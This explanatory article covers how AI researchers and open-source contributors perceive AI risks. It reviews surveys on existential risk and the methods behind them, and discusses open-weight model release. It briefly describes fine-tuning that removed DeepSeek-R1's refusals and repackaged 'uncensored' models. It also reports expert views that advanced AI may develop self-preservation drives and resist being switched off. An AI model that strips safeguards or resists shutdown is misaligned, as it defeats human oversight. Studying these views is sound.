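# How AI Engineers and Open-Source Contributors View the Risks of What They Build

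## Who builds AI systems and how their views are studied

AI practitioners are the people, paid or unpaid, who design, train, adapt or ship artificial intelligence systems. They decide what a system can do and who gets a copy, usually before any regulator or customer has seen it. The possible dangers range from a hiring tool that marks down women to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Social scientists, journalists and practitioners themselves have tried to find out what practitioners think of these dangers. The evidence is patchy, partly because practitioners have so little in common.

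Academic researchers develop methods, datasets and often fairly small models, and publish under their own names. Company engineers mostly build existing models, often trained by someone else, into products such as help desks or stock-keeping systems. Far fewer people work at frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. These employees see systems before the public does, but confidentiality rules limit what they can say about them.

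Open-source maintainers look after shared code by reviewing the changes that strangers propose and deciding which to accept. Some draw a salary for this work, although the popular image is of an unpaid volunteer. France has publicly funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with over 3.5 billion downloads (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). Hobbyists take a published model, train it a little further on their own pictures or text (called fine-tuning), and put the result online. Thousands of them began doing so after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. These groups overlap. Someone whose day job is ranking advertisements may maintain a library at night, and may think about misuse quite differently in the two roles.

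How much each group matters depends on what one counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading models. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share going to accounts with no affiliation rose from about 17% to 39%. Universities stayed at around 9%. Some of the busiest accounts belong to groups that mainly repackage other people's models through quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These figures measure how widely models are downloaded rather than how many people build them, and they leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, which account for much of the work at frontier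 laboratories.

### Open source, open weights and Freedom 0

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change, share and use for any purpose. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, trace the practice to the 1950s, when users of commercial computers could routinely see the source code. Companies later closed their code, and in response the free software movement formed in the 1980s to demand that everyone be free to run, study, modify and share programs. Its advocates call the freedom to run a program for any purpose Freedom 0. The term "open source" came later, to keep the movement's practices but drop the politics that put businesses off. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, maintains the definition and approves licences that meet it.

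Freedom 0 bears most directly on risk, because a maintainer who accepts it gives up the right to choose users, including those she finds repugnant. Some licences forbid named uses, but they fall outside the definition. The freedom to modify and share limits her control further, because anyone may fork a project by copying the code and developing it separately. Forks protect users if a maintainer abandons or spoils a project. But if a maintainer deletes a face-swapping feature on ethical grounds, someone else may release a fork that restores it within a week.

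The freedoms associated with open-source software are hard to apply to AI models. Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a person can learn very little by reading them. Paris and colleagues argue that code and weights alone do not provide these freedoms, because nobody can properly study or modify a model without documentation and training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires code, weights and "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but not the data itself. Critics objected to that concession.

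Most models that people call open source do not meet even this standard. They are more accurately called open-weight models, because anyone can download and run the weights, often without access to the training data or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places open-weight models in the middle of a scale of openness. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use a model at all, or can use it only through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests). At the open end, anyone can use the weights, code and data without restriction. Downloads on Hugging Face have shifted away from the open end. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

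The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) observes that when a model's data and code stay hidden, its developers' decisions become defaults for those who build on it. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a few teams set the defaults for many others.

### From training run to product

Releasing a model's weights shifts control from the developer to the people who download them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1 and released its weights in January 2025. Before the release, DeepSeek could have retrained, delayed or shelved the model, but afterwards it could publish a better version without being able to make people switch to it.

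Perplexity, an American AI search company, further trained DeepSeek's model to answer questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which the original had avoided or answered by repeating the party's position. The page for the new model, *R1 1776*, describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, which human annotators and other language models used to check for evasive answers. Perplexity's training undid a deliberate choice by DeepSeek about how its model should behave, and the same technique can also remove a safeguard against weapons advice.

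Perplexity then put its version on Hugging Face. Either company can take the page down, but neither can delete copies that people have already downloaded. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reported that Perplexity also sells access to the model through its own API. Perplexity runs the same weights there on servers it controls, so it can add a filter, change the model or switch it off for every API customer at once.

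Users of many finished products can't see this history. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued the model's training on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The launch announcement did not mention Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted traces of Kimi and pressed the company. A Cursor executive then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base.

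The owner of a product can still replace the model it runs on. Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, told two committees of the US Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Moonshot has no comparable control over Cursor. One of the two committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

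Hugging Face can make a model harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. It does little to stop determined ones, who can find copies elsewhere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models whose makers have stripped out the refusals, found that other people repackage each one 2.4 times on average, so copies remain on other accounts and sites after the original is taken down. Developers also cannot watch what happens to their models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes attempts to embed watermarks or fingerprints that would let developers trace a model's descendants, but says these are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

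Neither model weights nor source code can be recalled once published. Most software ages, though, and its users come back for security fixes, so the maintainer keeps some influence. A file of weights can run offline unchanged for years, and its users have no reason to contact the developer again. This is why so much of the argument about risk is about the decision to release weights, and why some developers prefer to release in stages.

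### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the natural way to estimate how common a view is, but drawing a fair sample requires something like a list of the population. Such a list nearly exists for academics, because conference papers include names and email addresses. Companies do not share their staff directories, and nobody keeps a register of hobbyists who publish models under pseudonyms. Most surveys of AI practitioners therefore sample researchers who publish, even though unaffiliated accounts now draw the largest share of downloads from Hugging Face. Ratings on a five-point scale also leave out people's reasoning, and two people who both call a risk "high" may have different disasters in mind, decades apart.

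Interviews help researchers understand the reasoning behind people's views. A maintainer can explain how she learned that someone had misused her code, whom she told, what she considered doing and why she decided against it. Twenty such interviews can reveal considerations that no questionnaire designer would have thought to include, but they do not reliably show how common a view is. If 14 of 20 interviewees mention legal liability, it does not follow that 70% of maintainers worry about it, because interviewers often recruit through acquaintances and do not ask everyone the same questions.

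Employees who put their names to a public petition or open letter against their employer can face consequences, so a signature deserves more weight than a ticked box on a survey. But signatories endorse a whole text that someone else drafted, and it is almost impossible to tell what everyone else thinks. A colleague who did not sign may disagree, may fear losing her visa, or may never have opened the email. Five hundred genuine signatures at a company of 50,000 show that at least 500 employees object, but not how many more do.

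Observed behaviour includes resignations, deleted projects, delayed launches and choices of licence. This evidence has the large advantage of not depending on people's honesty about their own conduct, but it usually doesn't show their motives. A maintainer who shuts down a voice-cloning project might fear fraud, a lawsuit or another year of handling bug reports unpaid. The records also need interpretation. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a tool for running language models, automatically downloads a small older model called OPT-125M during its own testing, which raises the model's download count even though hardly anyone uses it. Refusals leave the least evidence because no log exists of the systems that engineers quietly declined to build.

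### How answers mislead

Self-selection is the bias that arises when the people who answer, or sign, differ from those who do not. Take an invented company with 1,000 engineers, of whom 200 are seriously worried about AI. A researcher emails all of them a survey on AI risk. The subject appeals to the worried, and half of them reply, which makes 100. Only one in eight of the other 800 replies, which also makes 100. The researcher reports that 50% of engineers are worried when the truth is 20%. In general, if a share *p* holds a view, and those people respond at rate *a* while the rest respond at rate *b*, the survey will show

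*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The formula does not include the size of the company, so ten thousand engineers with the same habits would produce the same 50%. The margin of error would be narrow, which can make the result look more reliable than it is. Researchers can correct for age or job title if they know how these are distributed among all the staff, but this helps little when people respond because they are worried.

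Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. Suppose an interviewer asks the head of a software team whether she checks for possible misuse before each release. Her company has published ethical principles, and her manager arranged the interview. She has run such a check once, but she replies that the team always tries to. The bias can work in either direction. People will overstate their concern where colleagues admire caution, while a worried contributor may keep quiet in a community that prizes unrestricted sharing.

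Anonymous questionnaires reduce the problem. Another remedy is the list experiment, in which researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have shipped a feature I thought was harmful." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 suggests that about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to say so directly. The estimate is noisy, so the method needs a large sample.

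Even a sincere survey answer may be a poor predictor of what an engineer will do. In a hypothetical survey, 60 of 100 engineers say they would refuse to work on software that ranks asylum claims. A year later, their company wins a contract to build it. Five of them ask for a transfer and one resigns. The other 54 may still have meant what they said, but their choice is now more complicated than the one in the survey. Some have mortgages or hold visas tied to the job. Others work on a login page that the asylum system shares, and do not think of themselves as working on that system. A few have decided they can do more good by staying to argue about the error rate. An engineer who never expected to object can also end up refusing when faced with an actual contract.

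## What AI researchers say worries them, and how the question shapes the answer

The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other, mostly because they asked different questions. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 5%, and at least four in ten respondents said 10% or more. Both teams emailed people who had published papers, so the groups they reached were broadly similar.

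### Asking for one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of researchers with papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The UCL team identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. It sent two reminders, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses.

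About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, 81% were men and 71% had PhDs. They worked in 92 countries, although the questionnaire was available only in English. Like most such surveys, this one missed practitioners who do not publish.

The open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting them with software, found that unhelpful, and sorted them by hand. It ended up with 51 categories and put each answer into as many as three. These are some of them:

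| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

The percentages in the full table add up to about 137% because many people who were asked for one thing mentioned two or three. The 3.4% therefore includes everyone who mentioned existential risk at all, about 126 people. The paper's text rounds it to 3%.

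The existential risk category is arguably too narrow, because someone who fears that nobody will be able to control advanced AI would count under "alignment and control", which covers whether AI systems pursue what people want. Three smaller categories are also closely related: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five together account for at most 12% of answers, and less if any answer counts under two of them. An equally broad grouping of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use covers nearly 25%.

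That 25% is a little hard to interpret. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, observes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case. The line between the top two categories is also unclear. The team's sample answer for misuse, "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", would fit just as well under malicious use.

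O'Donovan and colleagues point out that answers like this imply that the technology and its makers are neutral and that the problem lies with the users. But two thirds of the same respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, but the team didn't define the term, so some respondents may have meant open weights.

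Researchers were much more optimistic about AI than the British public. About 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 57% of the public thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. The two groups agreed far more about harms than about benefits. From a list of possible negative effects, both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public's next choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The researchers were surveyed worldwide and the public only in the UK, but the team checked its UK respondents separately and found no substantial differences.

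In the sample, women were twice as likely as men to worry about bias (8% against 4%). Industry researchers worried more than academics about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Almost none of them named the environment, against 2% of academics. About the same share of each group named existential risk. A better predictor of that concern was whether researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a machine that matches people in all areas) was inevitable. Of those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group named hype, against 10% of the second.

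Some of the differences in these splits may be due to luck. At the paper's threshold of *p* < 0.05, comparing about 50 categories across the team's five splits would produce about a dozen "significant" differences by luck alone. The gaps on hype and the environment have *p*-values of 0.00002, far too small for luck to be a likely explanation. The paper gives no *p*-value for the gap on jobs.

### Asking for a probability

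*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third of AI Impacts' surveys. In October 2023 the group wrote to every author it could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the about 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 replied.

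Nearly all respondents were asked about extinction twice. First, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person was randomly assigned one of three more direct questions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

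| What respondents put a probability on | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

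The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the first question, one person in ten gave the worst outcome at least a 25% chance.

Losing control of advanced AI, the last row, is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways combined. Yet its median was twice as high. No individual was inconsistent, because each saw only one wording. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause gave people a story to imagine, and a vivid story seems more likely than an abstract one. Adding a 100-year limit should have lowered the answers noticeably if people saw much danger after that, but the median did not move and the mean fell by less than two points.

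Wording had a larger effect on questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though one would expect similar dates. Forecasts also depended on whether people named a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away when people named a year and 34 years away when they named a probability.

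The most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite is a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. People gave the tiny numbers after seeing examples of rare events, such as the odds of dying by lightning. Nobody knows whether AI researchers' answers would shift as much. Katja Grace, the survey's leader, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, that they probably would not. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million would presumably type 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would type 5%. This seems right for the median, although it does not show that 5% is a careful estimate.

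### How the same people can give both answers

Imagine 100 researchers who answer both surveys. Asked for the probability that AI leads to extinction, 20 of them say 0%, 40 say 5%, 37 say 15% and 3 say 50%. The median is 5%. The mean is

(20 × 0 + 40 × 5 + 37 × 15 + 3 × 50) / 100 = 9.05%,

and 40 of the 100 put the risk at 10% or more. These figures are very close to the real ones for AI Impacts' first question. Now ask the same people for the one thing that most worries them. The three who said 50% name extinction, and the other 97 name something else. The headline is that 3% of researchers worry most about extinction, and nobody has changed their mind.

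People tend to worry about things that are close, likely and partly their own doing, which may explain the seemingly strange answers of the 37 who said 15%. Suppose one of them works on video generation. She thinks there is a 15% chance that AI ends very badly for humanity, probably long after she has retired. She is also nearly certain that someone will use fake video to mislead voters this year, perhaps with a tool she helped to build. Asked what worries her most, she writes about fake video. A 15% chance of losing everyone outweighs any election if you multiply probabilities by deaths, but she was asked what worries her. Grace (2017) had a similar impression from the first AI Impacts survey, held in 2016. She thought many AI researchers assumed there was no point worrying about something decades before it was likely to happen.

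Real respondents combined views in much the same way. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In a subset of 671 respondents, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents weren't told whose concerns the question meant, so someone could dismiss killer-robot stories in the press and still be worried about AI.

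AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worse inequality (71%). This list looks much like UCL's, which is probably the best evidence that the contrasting headlines came more from the questions than from the samples.

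O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. That is fair as a description of what is on researchers' minds, but it doesn't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask them that. Nor does a median of 5% show that the typical researcher spends much time thinking about extinction. Most of AI Impacts' respondents evidently don't, since only about 10% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

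### Who answered, and what the critics say

The UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which is the 7,595 people who started the survey divided by the 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 (4.3%). AI Impacts compares its own 15% with 4% for UCL, which is not quite fair because the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer and excludes bounced emails from the total. Counting only people who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts still did far better, and the $50 payment helped, since its paid pilot group responded at a substantially higher rate than its unpaid one.

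A low response rate matters only if it comes with self-selection. Suppose 20% of the researchers UCL invited would have named existential risk. By the self-selection formula given earlier, the survey would show 3.4% only if those researchers were about one-seventh as likely to reply as everyone else, which is hard to believe. AI Impacts' result is more sensitive to self-selection. About 58% of its respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the median would drop below 5%, but the true share holding that view would still be 41%.

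A survey at a public event at Harvard University suggests how strong self-selection can be. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience a lightly edited version of AI Impacts' main extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The edits or two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are an unusual group.

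AI Impacts did more than UCL to address this problem. It did not mention risk in its invitation, and it looked up public information about several hundred people who did not reply. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. The *FAQ* makes the stronger argument that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and such people are unlikely to have taken part to warn about risk. I think this largely rules out the idea that campaigners produced the result.

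The same fact also weakens the number because people who have barely thought about a subject are not giving an expert judgement on it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis and objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. His second objection applies to the first question in the table above, but the question about "future AI advances" doesn't require that assumption and produced the same median. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

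Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that senior people ignore such emails, and the citation figures support this. Other critics pointed to money from funders who worry about existential risk, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the survey. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias. She defends asking for guesses by arguing that people used to say nobody in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses show that this is false. But she concedes that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague, and that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

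O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. AI Impacts criticizes the UCL team for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for not making clear how it chose whom to survey. The 2026 paper does explain how the team built its list, but on non-response bias it says only that some self-selection is likely. UCL's open question also isn't fully neutral, because it assumes that respondents are worried. Anyone with two serious worries has to choose between them or ignore the instructions.

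### Smaller and more recent surveys

The AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey drew 475 responses. Of these, 67% came from academia and 19% from corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students (AAAI, 2025).

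O'Donovan and colleagues quote two of the results. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. The second result is less informative than it seems, since few people would argue for an unacceptable profile. It also doesn't show which risks respondents had in mind.

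Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a different kind of expert using a Delphi study, in which panellists give ratings, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 panellists took part in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, they needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI research lab, a safety organisation or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore contains many more risk specialists than builders. Some members put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

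For 18 of 24 risks, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if nobody took extra precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These figures can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%, because the panel's bar for a catastrophe was much lower. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy. AI-assisted fraud that cost more than $100 billion would count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do.

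The panel's answers also varied with the wording of the question. Besides rating severity, everyone picked the three risks that most concerned them. The most common picks were weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and concentration of power (24%). Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these picks but 20th by severity, partly because people rated severity only in their own areas but could pick from all 24 risks.

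Most of these answers predate the models of 2026. AI Impacts collected its responses in October 2023 and UCL in the summer of 2024. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as coming soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been questioning a fixed panel since the summer of 2025. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts who twice rated how much AI will matter to society by 2040 raised their rating only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

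This panel's wording has drawn criticism too. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader who had checked the full report commented that the post may well have misreported this result. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the question's framing, which made respondents choose among three ready-made scenarios.

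Even the spring 2026 answers were soon out of date. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

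## How views differ by expertise, employer and place in the supply chain

Medians and rankings do not show how hope and worry combine in one person. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may also expect AI to cure cancer, or may expect very little from it. Some social scientists have grouped AI practitioners by these combinations and looked for what each group has in common. Others have interviewed engineers at different stages between the research laboratory and the finished product about which harms they consider it their responsibility to prevent.

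### Hope and worry in the same person

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed people at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. About 29,700 received an invitation in March 2022, and 2,352 answered, a response rate of 8%. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various consequences. Bao sorted them by their ratings of four benefits (a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism) and four risks (worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs).

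Bao sorted the respondents by latent class analysis. The method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. If group *k* makes up a share *πₖ* of the population, the chance that a random person gives the answers *x₁*, *x₂* and so on is

P(*x*) = Σₖ *πₖ* × P(*x₁* | *k*) × P(*x₂* | *k*) × …

A computer searches for the group sizes and answer patterns that make the real answers most probable. The researcher tries different numbers of groups and prefers a model that fits well without using too many groups.

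Each respondent then gets a probability of belonging to each group. Suppose 60% of people are "ambivalent" and 40% are "positive", and that 90% of the ambivalent group and 30% of the positive group agree that AI will cost people their jobs. Ambivalent people who agree make up 54% of all respondents (0.6 × 0.9), and positive people who agree make up 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so a respondent who agrees has an 82% chance of being ambivalent (0.54 / 0.66). If she also says that AI is unlikely to threaten personal liberty, as 10% of the ambivalent group and 70% of the positive group do, her chance of being ambivalent drops to 39%. Latent profile analysis works the same way but describes each group by its average scores.

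In a dissertation on the survey, Luye Bao found five groups of scientists. In 2025 Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a second analysis of the survey, which used latent profiles and compared the scientists with the American public. Its results, as quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, appear here beside those of the dissertation.

| Profile | Scientists, 2022 analysis | Scientists, 2025 analysis | Public, 2025 analysis |
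|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive (low risks, high benefits) | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risks, low benefits) | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The two analyses used the same answers from scientists and found almost the same share to be ambivalent, but in the second the share of sceptics halved and the ambiguous group tripled. This is because the boundary between "middling" and "high" depends on the model. The public's figures, which come from a survey of 2,700 adults, are just as sensitive to the model. *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, had sorted the same survey earlier and classed 29% of the public as ambivalent. Scientists were more likely than the public to be ambivalent by either 12 or 20 percentage points, depending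 on which sorting of the public is used.

The plain averages avoid this problem. On a seven-point scale, scientists and the public rated the risks almost equally: 4.6 each for threats to personal liberty, and 5.2 and 5.1 respectively for giving some people too much power. Scientists rated the benefits higher, at 5.2 for the economy and 5.3 for health, compared with the public's 3.7 and 4.0. The UCL survey found a similar gap between researchers and the British public.

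"Ambivalent" here describes anyone who expects both good and bad consequences, whether or not they feel torn. It would also include a hurried respondent who ticked "likely" for every consequence. None of the eight consequences was extinction, so the results do not show how many scientists worried about that. The timing is also a problem, because the public answered in early 2020 and the scientists two years later, both before ChatGPT came out.

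McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and a sample of American adults in 2024 and found a similar gap. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Asked about the next 20 years, 73% of experts and 23% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Both groups were doubtful about AI in news and elections and wanted more regulation.

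Differences in knowledge may explain the gap, but so may career choice, since people who expect good things from AI are more likely to go into the field. Personal circumstances may also explain it. AI experts are well paid, and one who expects to benefit personally may be right, as may a translator who expects to lose work. These surveys cannot separate the three explanations.

Experts may also draw finer distinctions than the public. PsyPost's *experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a study in which researchers' ratings ranged from very positive to very negative depending on the scenario, while the public viewed nearly every scenario with similar concern. Similarly, Bao's sceptical scientists doubted that AI would help national security but saw a moderate chance that it would improve health.

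Politics predicted attitudes better than scientific field did. Liberal scientists in Bao's sample saw more risk and less benefit than conservative ones. Those who followed political news closely also saw more risk, though worry about AI could equally lead someone to follow the news. Men expected more benefit than other respondents but about the same risk. People who collaborate across disciplines saw slightly less risk, although Bao had predicted they would see more risk and more benefit. Together, the factors in the model explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit, so two scientists of the same age, sex, field and politics could still disagree widely.

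### Familiarity with safety research

People who worry about catastrophic risk often suspect that those who aren't worried have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Participants rated how well they knew several technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI.

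The answers fell into two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a misbehaving system. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. People with the first set of beliefs generally wanted AGI sooner.

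Field identified these clusters of beliefs from correlations. Unlike Bao, Field did not sort people into groups, and many respondents evidently held beliefs from more than one cluster. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

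Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The paper's abstract overstates the lack of knowledge by reporting that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

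People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

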